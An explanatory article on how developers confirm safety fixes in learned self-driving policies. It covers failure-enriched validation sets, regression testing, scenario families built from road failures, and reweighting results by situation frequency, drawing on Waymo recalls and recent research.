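# Confirming a safety fix in a learned driving policy with validation sets that include known failures

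## Learned driving policies, rare failures and what counts as a fix

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns what a vehicle senses, or a description of the scene around it, into a planned path or control commands such as steering and braking. It may make up most of the driving software or run alongside conventional code. When the vehicle makes a dangerous mistake, the developer changes the system and then needs separate evidence that the change worked. For example, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to examine whether a software update had stopped the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, from passing stopped school buses. It did so because most of the violations came after Waymo had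 reported the update complete.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a policy ignores a stop sign held by a road worker in 20% of encounters. Such encounters occur on 1 trip in 10,000, while all the policy's other failures together occur on 1 trip in 1,000. Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over a similar real problem, at intersections where people direct the traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the recall followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

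### Why a learned policy is hard to repair in one place

Engineers traditionally build driving software as a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and they write the planning rules by hand. If such a vehicle drives past the road worker, an engineer can look for the rule that should have applied, correct it, and trace which other situations invoke it. The correction can still have side effects because rules interact, but the engineer can at least read the rules. However, the list of rules never ends. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes engineers spending years on heuristics for rare situations. It contrasts this with models trained on millions of hours of fleet data, which respond sensibly to construction zones or emergency vehicles although nobody programmed the response. When one of these models responds wrongly, engineers can't trace the error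 to a line of code.

In the notation of *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a learned planner is a function π_θ from observations to a trajectory τ, where θ stands for the weights of a neural network. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress that this function can have plenty of internal structure, such as maps, detected objects or lane layouts, and is "end-to-end" because those parts are trained together to improve the final driving behaviour. They add that a jointly trained system can be harder to debug than a modular one, since it may be unclear which part caused the failure.

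Training proceeds by small corrections. The developer feeds the network a scene x, measures with a loss function L how far the output lies from the desired one, and shifts the weights by −η∇L(x), where η is a small step size. But the same weights also produce the output in every other scene. To a first approximation, the loss in some other scene x′ changes by

−η ∇L(x′) · ∇L(x).

If the gradients for x and x′ point broadly the same way, training on x also improves performance on x′, which is how a policy generalises. If they point in opposing directions, training on x unintentionally worsens performance on x′.

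*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such effects can reach. The study took two research planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, treated a starting version of each as the deployed policy (the one now driving), and retrained it on seven groups of real driving logs, one group after another. In one set-up, the original Diffusion Planner network was frozen and only small added modules were trained, equal to 0.61% of its parameters. In the main run of that set-up, the simulated driving score, averaged over the seven groups, fell from 0.823 to 0.318. The starting version had passed 48 of 56 scenarios; the retrained one failed 28 of those 48 and passed 2 that the starting version had failed, so changing very few weights can still change behaviour a lot. The score runs from 0 to 1 and each group counts for a seventh, so no single group can account for more than about 0.14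 of the fall. Most of the fall seems to have come in the last round of training, because the score had still averaged about 0.79 over the first six rounds.

Mixing stored examples from earlier groups into each new round, a method known as replay, can protect against such losses. With replay, the same planner ended at 0.828, with one scenario lost and two gained. Replay worked less well on PlanTF, where 9 scenarios went from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass. A quarter of the 56 verdicts changed, while the number of passes moved only from 32 to 28. These results come from research planners on small simulated panels, and a commercial developer may well have more data and better safeguards, but the mechanism is the same.

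### Four kinds of fix

The obvious repair for the road worker case is to add training data: recordings or simulations of workers with stop signs, together with the correct response. Most policies learn by imitation, copying human or expert drivers. Guan and colleagues explain that an expert's recordings cover the states an expert gets into, but the policy may make a small error and reach states that the recordings hardly contain. Examples of good stops may not teach the policy what to do when it detects the sign late. Developers therefore add disturbed starting positions, synthetic failures and corrections of the policy's own mistakes. The policy may also learn the wrong cue. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several such shortcuts in learned planners, including copying the expert's previous action. In the invented case, if orange cones stand near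 every worker in the new recordings, the policy might learn to brake for cones.

The developer can also change the training objective. A common objective penalises the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. Guan and colleagues warn that this rewards imitating a single recorded future and does not teach the policy to choose among safe alternatives. It also gives the same penalty for stopping two metres short of the human's stopping point as for stopping two metres beyond it, even if the worker is standing at the farther point. A developer might add a heavy penalty for passing a held-up sign, or use reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in simulation and receives rewards based on the outcome. Too heavy a penalty could produce a vehicle that stops for every worker, including those whose signs read SLOW.

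An added rule or safety layer checks or alters the learned policy's output without changing the policy. For example, the research system UniAD adjusts its planned path to avoid space that it predicts other objects will occupy. *Old-School Planners* reports that the strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a public benchmark of recorded driving, combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement. Such a layer is easier to add when the policy outputs a path rather than direct steering commands, because software can check a path for collisions or road edges before the vehicle moves. In the road worker example, the rule might reject any path that passes a detected hand-held stop sign. The rule has no effect if the detector misses the sign, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority when obeying the sign conflicts with, for example, making way for an ambulance.

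Finally, the developer can narrow the operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, times and conditions in which the system may drive. Waymo did this in April 2026. According to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied vehicle detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which its vehicles might meet a flooded fast road, and it continued developing the final remedy. A regulator can impose the same kind of limit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 after they repeatedly entered construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported.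 Narrowing the domain is quick and leaves the policy unchanged, but it depends on knowing in advance where the hazard will be, which is feasible for planned roadworks and much less so for a worker who steps out beside a burst water main.

Real remedies tend to mix these. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on an earlier round of construction-zone incidents, Waymo gave two possible causes: the vehicle failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company first restricted freeway driving. It then released software with better recognition, different priorities and a lower speed in suspected zones, and made more remote assistance available. The filing does not identify which of these parts, if any, used a learned model. Whether they did matters for confirming the fix, because retraining a network and changing a priority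 in a written rule put different amounts of other driving at risk.

### Scenarios, loops and test sets

A scenario usually means a short stretch of driving that a tester can run, defined by a road layout, the vehicle's starting state and the behaviour of other road users. But *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls the starting state plus the movements of the surroundings a test case, and reserves "scenario" for the full sequence of states that results once the vehicle has responded. A fixed set of criteria, called an oracle, then determines whether the result is a pass or a fail. A failure case is a recorded or constructed scenario in which some version of the policy behaved unsafely.

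Test results depend on the oracle, the rule that decides whether a policy passes a scenario. In *ContinualDrive* a policy passes if the vehicle causes no collision, keeps to the drivable area and the right direction, and makes a minimum of progress over 20 seconds. These criteria are sensible for general driving, but a policy that drove past the road worker without hitting anyone could pass. An oracle can also be too strict. If the worker turns the sign to STOP when the vehicle is three metres away at full speed, no policy can comply, so the resulting failure is useless as evidence. This problem is common. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, an automatic scenario generator, in which other vehicles were found to be at fault in 151.

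Testers can run a scenario in open or closed loop. In open loop, they score the policy's plan on recorded inputs, so the plan does not affect what happens next. In closed loop, the policy's actions move the vehicle and so change what it sees next. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they cannot show whether the policy recovers from its own errors. The two methods can also give conflicting results on whether an update helped. In *ContinualDrive*, the retrained PlanTF policy had a lower open-loop error than the deployed one in 6 of 12 runs, but a worse closed-loop score in all 12.

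A validation set is the set of scenarios on which a developer judges candidate policies, the changed versions under consideration for release. The developer does not train on these scenarios but does use the results to choose between candidates, which gradually makes the set less reliable as evidence. Suppose 20 candidates would each pass 90% of all relevant scenarios in the long run. On a validation set of 100 scenarios, the luckiest candidate will typically pass about 95, and the developer will pick that one. A sealed test set guards against this because its scenarios play no part in training or in any development decision, and the developer uses it only for the final check. Keeping training logs out of the tests is not enough to make a test set sealed. Li, Mao and colleagues kept them out, but still say that their largest panel, 720 scenarios from the development pool, "is not an independent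 test split".

### Why the average hides the fix

Suppose the developer retrains the policy of the invented example, and the failure rate in road-worker encounters drops from 20% to 4%. For the people holding the signs this is a fivefold improvement. Over a million trips, with at most one failure per trip and no change in the rest of the driving, the count looks like this:

| Per million trips | Deployed policy | Candidate policy |
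|---|---|---|
| Road-worker encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Failures in those encounters | 20 | 4 |
| All other failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total failures | 1,020 | 1,004 |
| Share of all trips | 0.102% | 0.1004% |

The total failure rate falls from about 0.102% to 0.100% of trips, or from about 1,020 to 1,000 failures in a million trips. Chance alone would typically move a count of this size by about 30 in either direction, so a million ordinary trips could easily show no improvement or an apparent worsening. The developer can avoid this problem by using a failure-enriched set, a validation set in which known failures and rare situations are far more common than on the road, but must reweight the results before treating them as a road-wide rate.

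The average can also hide both a fix and new failures when they offset each other. If the other failures rose by 1.6%, from 1,000 to 1,016, they would cancel the whole gain and leave the total the same as before the update. Confirming a fix therefore requires separate checks of whether the old failure is gone, whether it is gone in similar situations, and whether anything else is worse.

One successful rerun of the old failure is weak evidence of a fix. The deployed policy already stops in 80% of road-worker encounters, so an unchanged policy would often pass a single new trial. A claim that the failure is gone should also include a failure rate, because even the improved policy fails to stop for the sign once in 25 encounters.

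Similar situations need separate tests because a learned policy may not behave consistently across them. A vehicle that stops for a half-hidden worker at dusk may still fail to stop for one in plain view at noon. Li, Sifakis and colleagues use "rationality" to mean that a vehicle which passes a harder test also passes the easier ones, and "determinacy" to mean that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre from one state would also complete it from any intermediate state along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not satisfy these properties. A developer who tests only the hardest version of the road-worker scene may therefore miss failures in the simpler ones.

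An update that fixes one failure can also cause regressions, which are losses of performance elsewhere. The natural unit for measuring them is the pass-to-fail case, a scenario that the deployed policy passes and the candidate fails. The opposite is a fail-to-pass case. The candidate has to be compared with the deployed policy because that is the policy it would replace. Backward transfer, a standard measure in continual learning research, instead compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group of data. In the PlanTF runs of *ContinualDrive*, performance had, on average, already dropped by that point, and backward transfer showed no detectable change.

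## Turning a failure on the road into a repeatable test case

To compare a candidate policy with the deployed one, testers need scenarios they can run repeatedly. Many of the most useful scenarios begin as events on the road. Someone has to notice the event, save the recording and find the cause. Engineers then decide what the vehicle should have done and write a criterion that software can check.

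### Noticing the failure

The failure in the invented road-worker example produces much less evidence than a crash, which leaves damage, witnesses and usually a report. The vehicle drives past a hand-held STOP sign, usually without hitting anyone, and finishes its trip, so a routine trip summary shows nothing unusual.

During road testing, a safety driver can see a mistake coming and take over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), trained operators sat in the driver's seat for most of Waymo's first 20 million miles on public roads. A takeover marks the moment in the log when something looked wrong. It also cuts the event short, so the developer has to reconstruct the scene in simulation to learn whether the policy would have stopped by itself.

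A driverless vehicle's request for help from a remote assistant is also a useful marker, but the software sends one only when it detects a difficulty, so a policy that drives past the sign without detecting a problem sends no request. Many automatic triggers have the same gap. For example, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a BMW team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet, meaning every time the system brings a vehicle to a safe state, typically a stop, because it cannot continue normally. This trigger would alert the team to a vehicle that stopped beside the worker, but not to one that drove on.

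Software can also review the driving itself. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic", a group of models that search the fleet's logs for poor driving and help build evaluation sets. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic checks millions of road miles a week for compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Such a tool could find the road-worker failure even if nobody complained. But Waymo builds the Critic on the same foundation model as the driving software, so both might miss a kind of sign that the model recognises poorly. Neither account gives the share of failures that the Critic misses.

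People outside the company find some of the other failures. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists riders, the public and suppliers among the sources of safety concerns, and a school district's bus cameras have recorded Waymo vehicles passing stopped buses. Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an apparent traffic violation, Inside Global Tech reports. The manufacturer has 72 hours, or in some cases 24, to send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) says that a manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its driverless permit. Federal regulators also alert developers to patterns they find. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 8 July NHTSA wrote to developers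 of driverless systems about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

These channels produce duplicates and false alarms, so the developer has to triage the reports. In 2020, Waymo used a tiered system to analyse safety issues, and a board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams resolved them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. For the road-worker report, the developer would need to establish whether the sign really showed STOP, whether earlier reports describe the same mistake, how badly the encounter could have ended, and whether the fleet should avoid roadworks in the meantime. The lack of an injury shouldn't lower the priority much, because workers often hold these signs where traffic from both directions shares one lane.

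### From the log to a cause

The recording has to start well before the mistake. Suppose the vehicle approaches at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) and the worker turns the sign to STOP when the vehicle is 50 metres from where it should stop. A recording of only the last four seconds before the stopping point starts at 44 metres, when the sign has already changed. Besides sensor data, engineers need the planned paths, the control commands, any messages to and from remote assistants, and the software and map versions. Engineers should confirm that the deployed policy fails the rebuilt scenario before they credit a candidate with passing it, and they need the versions to do this.

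The vehicle could have driven past the worker's sign for several reasons. The perception software may have missed the worker, or detected a pedestrian without reading the sign. The policy may have had the sign in its input and followed a green traffic light anyway. A remote assistant may have wrongly told the vehicle to proceed, in which case retraining the policy would not fix the problem. In a modular system, engineers can check each module's output. With a jointly trained network, they can inspect whatever intermediate outputs it has and then change the simulated scene one detail at a time. If the vehicle reliably stops once they remove the green light, the light probably contributed to the failure.

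Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, automate part of this diagnosis. They argue that a collision is too coarse a signal for generating useful scenarios, because one policy may crash after recognising another vehicle late and another after wavering over which way to steer. SPHINX therefore examines the policy before it generates anything. For each frame of a simulated drive, it computes three quantities:

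- Γ, the share of the policy's visual attention that falls outside relevant regions such as lanes and other vehicles;
- U, the uncertainty of the control output, which it estimates by running the policy several times with random variation;
- Δ, the size of the change in the controls since the previous frame.

SPHINX uses a weighted sum, ρ = λ_g Γ + λ_u U + λ_Δ Δ, to find suspicious frames and groups them into short windows. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, labels each window "reasonable", "hesitant" or "unreasonable" and explains why. A language model then plans new scenarios based on the explanation, and conventional software turns the plans into simulator programs. SPHINX repairs or rejects a scenario if the simulator cannot run it, it violates physics or traffic rules, or a collision would be unavoidable. It also rejects scenarios that no longer target the diagnosed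 weakness.

In the paper's main example, a policy meets a vehicle driving the wrong way. The policy keeps accelerating and steers almost straight, then brakes fully in the last of five sampled frames. The diagnosis divides the crash into four problems: the policy approached too fast, attended too little to the other vehicle, hesitated over a manoeuvre, and did not treat the vehicle as a reason to take evasive action. These are more useful to a test designer than the label "collision" because each suggests different variants of the test.

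Do and colleagues retrained four learned driving models on the generated scenarios. The share of test scenarios that each model completed without an infraction rose from an average of 22–37% to 86–93%, compared with 42–70% for two rival generators. These gains may be inflated, because the test scenarios came from the three generators under comparison, and Do and colleagues do not say whether they were separate from the scenarios used in retraining. The evidence that the highlighted image regions drive the policy's decisions is also thin. It comes from one sequence of 13 frames, in which hiding those regions changed the steering but hiding random patches did not. It is also unclear how the wrong-way driver passed a rule check that requires other vehicles to keep to their direction of travel. The diagnostic step still looks useful for designing tests.

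### Writing a pass criterion

"Stop for the sign" is the obvious correct behaviour for the road worker, but a program needs to know where the vehicle should stop and when it may leave. Engineers might settle on these conditions, whose thresholds are again invented:

- While the sign shows STOP, the vehicle comes to rest at least 2 metres short of the worker and stays there.
- It brakes no harder than 4 m/s², so that traffic behind has time to react.
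- It moves off within 5 seconds of the sign changing to SLOW, if the road ahead is clear.
- It hits nothing and stays on the drivable road.

The test includes a condition on moving off so that a policy that stops at every worksite and never leaves will fail. The checking software must use the true positions in the simulated scene, or human labels if the test uses the original log. If it relied on the policy's own detections, a policy that never detected the sign would pass, because the checker would have no record of a sign to obey.

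Engineers can calculate how late the worker may turn the sign before a pass becomes impossible. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, a vehicle needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 11 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is about 21 metres. A simple way to check the criterion is to apply it to the original log, which should fail, and to recordings of good stops, which should pass.

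### From one log to a family

A candidate that passes the original log may only have learned something about that particular junction at dusk, so engineers vary the details and build a family of related scenarios. A small family for the road worker could look like this:

| Factor | Original log | Values in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | 11 m/s | 7, 11 or 15 m/s |
| Distance to the stopping point when the sign turns to STOP | 50 m | 30, 50 or 70 m |
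| Worker's position | Kerb | Kerb, centre line, or half hidden by a van |
| Light | Dusk | Noon, dusk, or night with work lamps |
| Road layout | Junction with a green traffic light | Junction with a green light, straight road, or bend |

Five factors with three values each give 243 combinations. In 27 of them, the vehicle travels at 15 m/s and has only 30 metres to stop, which would require braking at 5 m/s² and violate the second condition. Engineers have to either drop these or accept harder braking in them. Dropping them leaves 216 scenarios, which is plenty to run in simulation, but not all of them test the original fault. If the policy failed because it gave the green light priority over the sign, the 144 scenarios without a traffic light are still worth running but cannot reproduce that mistake.

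Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Bug2Scenario* where the original failure was a collision with another road user in the vehicle's path. When they gave a language model only a summary of the scene and the label "collision", it produced a variant in which the vehicle ran a red light. A tester who only counted failures would have accepted this variant, even though it does not test for the original collision.

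Their method starts from the scenario, the record of the run and the results of the automatic checks. A language model proposes a causal explanation and marks which parts are uncertain. The method then extracts a root-cause pattern, which lists the objects involved, how they interacted, the visible symptom, and the conditions that every variant must keep. For the road worker, the pattern might list the worker, the sign and the green light, and require both the sign and the light to be in view.

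The language model then generates possible changes to the other road users, the route, puddles and the weather. Fixed rules, rather than the model, determine where everything goes on the map, and further checks reject impossible placements and routes. After the simulator runs a variant, human reviewers compare the video and traces with the pattern. They label the original mechanism "strictly preserved", "partial or boundary", or "not preserved". The last label covers runs with no failure or a different failure.

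Cao and colleagues tested the method on failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system. DriveFuzz, a tool that alters simulated scenarios in search of violations, had triggered at least one automatic check in 169 of 1,000 runs. The study selected 30 of these failures and had six language models generate scenarios from each. For comparison, the same models worked from only the scene summary and the failure label. The comparison used one scenario per model and failure, or 180 for each method:

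| Outcome | With root-cause pattern | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in some recorded violation | 94 | 87 |
| Original mechanism strictly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Partly preserved, or a boundary case | 34 | 27 |
| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |

At least 29 of the 94 violations in the first column were not confirmed repeats of the original mechanism. A developer who counted every violation as a repeat would overstate the number of usable tests by almost half.

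The table gives weaker support to the root-cause pattern itself. The strict success rate was 36.1% with the pattern and 29.4% without it, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.104). If partial cases count as successes, the rates are 55.0% and 44.4%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). However, the test treats the 180 pairs as independent although they come from only 30 failures, so this result may be less reliable than it looks. For the 12 failures that involved a collision, the most dangerous kind, the pattern gave 8 strict repeats out of 72 and the simpler method gave 11, so there is no sign that the pattern helped with these.

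At first, the method produced no strict repeat for nine of the 30 failures. Feeding the results back to a language model produced strict repeats for three of the nine, but the last two rounds added 72 attempts without another success. The automatic checks were also imperfect. In a manual audit of the 169 DriveFuzz failures, the auditors disagreed with the recorded labels for 13 and marked 19 as uncertain. The study is good evidence that people need to review generated variants, and modest evidence for this way of generating them. It started from failures found in simulation, and although Cao and colleagues propose rerunning the families after a software update, they did not test this.

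### Mining fleet logs for rare situations

Generated variants include only the changes that a person specified or a model produced. Fleet logs contain other real encounters with road workers, including ones that the vehicle handled well, but engineers have to find them among millions of miles of ordinary driving.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public research dataset. Waymo's software applied selection rules to labels that other models had already attached to the logs, such as detected objects and their movements. It also used a multimodal language model to search for unusual objects. The categories include cut-ins, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. One construction-zone rule selects uniformed pedestrians directing traffic, a case similar to the invented road worker. Human reviewers then removed segments that were not rare.

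In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic step kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. The reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, which gives the paper's stated frequency of "less than 0.03%". This figure is the share of miles for all categories combined, so it does not give the chance of meeting any one situation on a trip. A particular situation, such as a worker with a sign, must be rarer.

The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although that many 20-second segments would last about 22 hours. The segments come from autonomous and manual driving and show rare situations, which are not necessarily failures. A developer would have to run the deployed policy on them to find out which ones it fails. The dataset also supports only open-loop scoring, because Xu and colleagues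 considered realistic sensor simulation too expensive.

Mining can miss the most important logs. If the labelling software fails to detect a worker, a rule that selects logs with workers in them will not retrieve that log. Searching the camera images can recover some of these cases if someone thinks to look for them.

### Failures nobody reports, and behaviour people dispute

In the invented example, the deployed policy drives past the sign 20 times in a million trips. Suppose automatic review finds 8 of these failures and outsiders report 5, with 2 found by both. The developer has 11 failures to turn into test cases and may not realise that 9 are missing. Those 9 could differ systematically from the 11. For instance, riders may be less likely to notice a sign at night, and an empty vehicle has no rider to complain. A candidate policy could then pass every scenario in the set and still fail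 in conditions the set doesn't cover.

The overlap between the two channels gives a rough estimate of the total number of failures. Assuming the channels find failures independently, the estimate is 8 × 5 / 2 = 20. In practice, both tend to find the most conspicuous failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also very imprecise because the channels share only two cases.

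Even when a failure is on record, people may disagree about what the vehicle should have done. For the validation segments of WOD-E2E, trained raters scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, considering safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. At least one path per scene had to be good. Xu and colleagues use several rated paths because a rare situation can have more than one reasonable response. For example, they note that a vehicle might sensibly partly leave the road to avoid an emergency, which many automatic scores would penalise heavily.

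This kind of score is useful for comparing research models but is not a good pass criterion. The published rules deduct 2 points for an illegal move, so a path with no other fault would score 8, above the paper's minimum of 6 for a safe and feasible path. The rules for scoring a model's plan also allow a wide margin in position. If the rated path starts at 11 m/s or more, the plan can be up to 7.2 metres further along the road than that path after five seconds and still count as a match. In the road worker case, a plan that stops beyond the sign could therefore match a rated path that stops in front of it.

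Some scenarios are still open to dispute even with precise thresholds. A worker may hold up STOP while waving the vehicle through, or turn the sign so late that the vehicle can stop only by braking hard in front of a lorry. The developer can accept several outcomes in such a scenario, provided it writes them down before testing the candidate. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept whatever the candidate did.

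## Building, weighting and maintaining the validation set

A family of road-worker scenarios can show whether a candidate policy stops for the sign, but not whether the policy still drives well elsewhere or how much the failure adds to the fleet's overall failure rate. Developers therefore combine such families with other scenarios in a validation set. The mix affects how engineers should interpret the results, and the set becomes less useful as they reuse it and as the vehicle changes.

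### What goes into the set

A useful set has four parts, which differ in how the deployed policy performs on them:

| Part of the set | Deployed policy | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures awaiting a fix | Fails | Drives past the hand-held STOP sign | Show whether the candidate removes the failure |
| Fixed failures, kept as regression tests | Passes, though an older version failed | Stays out of a closed lane | Catch the return of an old failure |
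| Rare situations it handles | Passes | Stops for a worker in plain view | Catch new failures in unusual situations |
| Ordinary driving | Almost always passes | Follows traffic, turns at lights | Catch damage to everyday driving |

*Progression, Regression, and Modular Testing* (2020), a page by the simulation software seller Applied Intuition, recommends running unfixed failures separately from the regression tests. These failures form a "progression" suite that runs nightly or hourly. Many of its scenarios fail day after day, but this does not stop engineers from merging new code. Regression tests run on every code change and are meant to stop a change that breaks existing behaviour.

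The page has no data on how well this works, but research on software testing makes a similar distinction. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) contrast debug testing, which looks for defects and typically ignores how often each situation occurs, with acceptance testing, which estimates quality in use and depends on those frequencies. They add that nobody has proved that hand-picked scenarios are better at finding faults. Randomly sampled driving may improve safety more under fairly common conditions.

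Rare situations that the deployed policy already handles are easy to leave out because they produce no incident reports, but omitting them biases the comparison in favor of the candidate policy. Suppose the deployed and candidate policies each fail in 20% of road-worker encounters, independently of each other. If engineers collect 100 encounters in which the deployed policy failed, the candidate will fail in only about 20 of them. It will look five times better, although the two policies fail equally often. If the engineers collect 500 encounters regardless of outcome, each policy will fail in about 100.

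### Over-representing failures and correcting for it

In the invented example, a vehicle meets a road worker with a sign on 1 trip in 10,000. A random sample of 2,500 trips would contain 0.25 such encounters on average, and about 78% of samples that size would contain none. Collecting 500 encounters this way would take about 5 million trips. The developer therefore over-represents them by building a failure-enriched set of, say, 500 road-worker cases and 2,000 ordinary ones.

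To recover a road rate from this set, the developer divides it into strata, each containing one type of situation, and computes

R = Σ w_s p_s,

where w_s is the share of trips on the road that belong to stratum s, and p_s is the policy's failure rate in that stratum. For the deployed policy and a candidate that fails only 4% of road-worker encounters, this gives:

| | Cases in set | Share of trips | Deployed policy fails | Candidate policy fails |
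|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker with sign | 500 | 0.01% | 100 (20%) | 20 (4%) |
| Ordinary driving | 2,000 | 99.99% | 2 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Raw failure share | 2,500 | – | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Reweighted road rate | – | 100% | 0.102% | 0.100% |

The raw share overstates the deployed policy's road rate by a factor of 40. It also overstates the update's effect, showing a 78% cut in failures when the overall rate falls by 1.6%. Some uncertainty remains after reweighting, because almost the entire total comes from the ordinary rate, which is estimated from two failures.

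The formula is a grouped version of a definition by Zhao and colleagues, who integrate over every possible scenario x: the probability of failure is ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx, where I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the frequency of x in operation. Grouping is reliable only if the mix of scenarios within each stratum resembles the mix on the road. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore requires both an exposure for each broad scenario type and a probability for each specific version of it. Suppose a policy fails 10% of road-worker encounters at noon, 20% at dusk and 30% at night. A stratum with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 20%. If 70% of real encounters happen in conditions like noon, 10% at dusk and 20% at night, the failure rate on the road is 15%.

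Engineers can also give rare failures more attention than they deserve. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may improve safety less than fixing a few bugs that cause failures more often. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) likewise suggests that developers may give extremely unlikely failures low priority or accept them as residual risks.

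This argument is weaker for the road worker, because a failure there can kill someone, yet it counts the same in R as a clumsy lane change. *Pass-Fail Criteria* sets a maximum rate for each severity level, and no single scenario type may exceed it. Suppose the limit for dangerous encounters with road workers is 5 per million trips. If the policy encounters road workers 100 times per million trips, it may fail in at most 5% of those encounters. The deployed policy far exceeds this limit and the candidate, at 4%, meets it, even though their overall rates are almost the same.

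### When the frequency is uncertain

The figure of 1 trip in 10,000 has to come from somewhere. Suppose the developer searched the logs of 40,000 trips and found four encounters. If encounters occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 27 to 256 per million trips. Suppose also that the update causes 10 new failures per million trips elsewhere:

| Encounters per million trips | Failures, deployed policy | Failures, candidate policy | Change in total, including 10 new failures |
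|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 5 | 1 | 6 more |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 6 fewer |
| 256 | 51 | 10 | 31 fewer |

The update makes the fleet slightly worse overall if the stratum's frequency is at the low end of the plausible range. At the high end, the update is a clear improvement, but the candidate exceeds the limit of 5 dangerous failures per million trips. The drop from 20% to 4% within the stratum doesn't depend on the frequency, so developers should report it separately. They can then check whether the release decision holds across the whole plausible range, and search more logs if it doesn't.

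More logs won't reduce some errors, because the count leaves out any encounters that automatic mining misses. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes estimates based on existing databases of real driving, such as naturalistic driving studies. These estimates avoid the fleet's blind spots, but the drivers in those databases may have used different roads at different hours. The frequency of encounters can also change, and would probably rise during the roadworks season or when the fleet starts serving a city that is digging up its tram lines.

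### Strata by difficulty and by situation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early attempt at Waymo to grade a large driving test set by difficulty. It tested whether adding reinforcement learning to imitation made a policy safer in hard situations. The team cut over 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving into 10-second segments. A separate "difficulty model" predicted whether a segment would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's internal planners drove it again in simulation. The team trained this model on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples labeled by humans, then built test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments by predicted difficulty.

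The table shows failure rates, meaning the share of segments with a collision or a departure from the road, for three policies trained on the hardest 10% of the training data:

| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected set | Route progress, unselected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation (BC) | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
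| Imitation plus reinforcement learning (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest 1%, but slightly more often on the unselected set, where the difference was within the variation between training runs. A developer who looked only at the unselected set would have missed the improvement. The combined policy covered less of the route than the human driver did, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously.

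Percentiles make reweighting easier because the hardest 1% of segments is by definition 1% of the driving, so its frequency doesn't have to be estimated. But these sets are too inconsistent with each other to reweight this way. All three policies failed more often on the unselected set than on the hardest half, which would be very odd if both sets came from the same driving. The inconsistency may arise because Lu and colleagues took the graded sets from a separate period.

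Difficulty scores also depend on the planner that the team used to define difficulty, and a policy can score better on the hardest 1% and still not stop for road workers.

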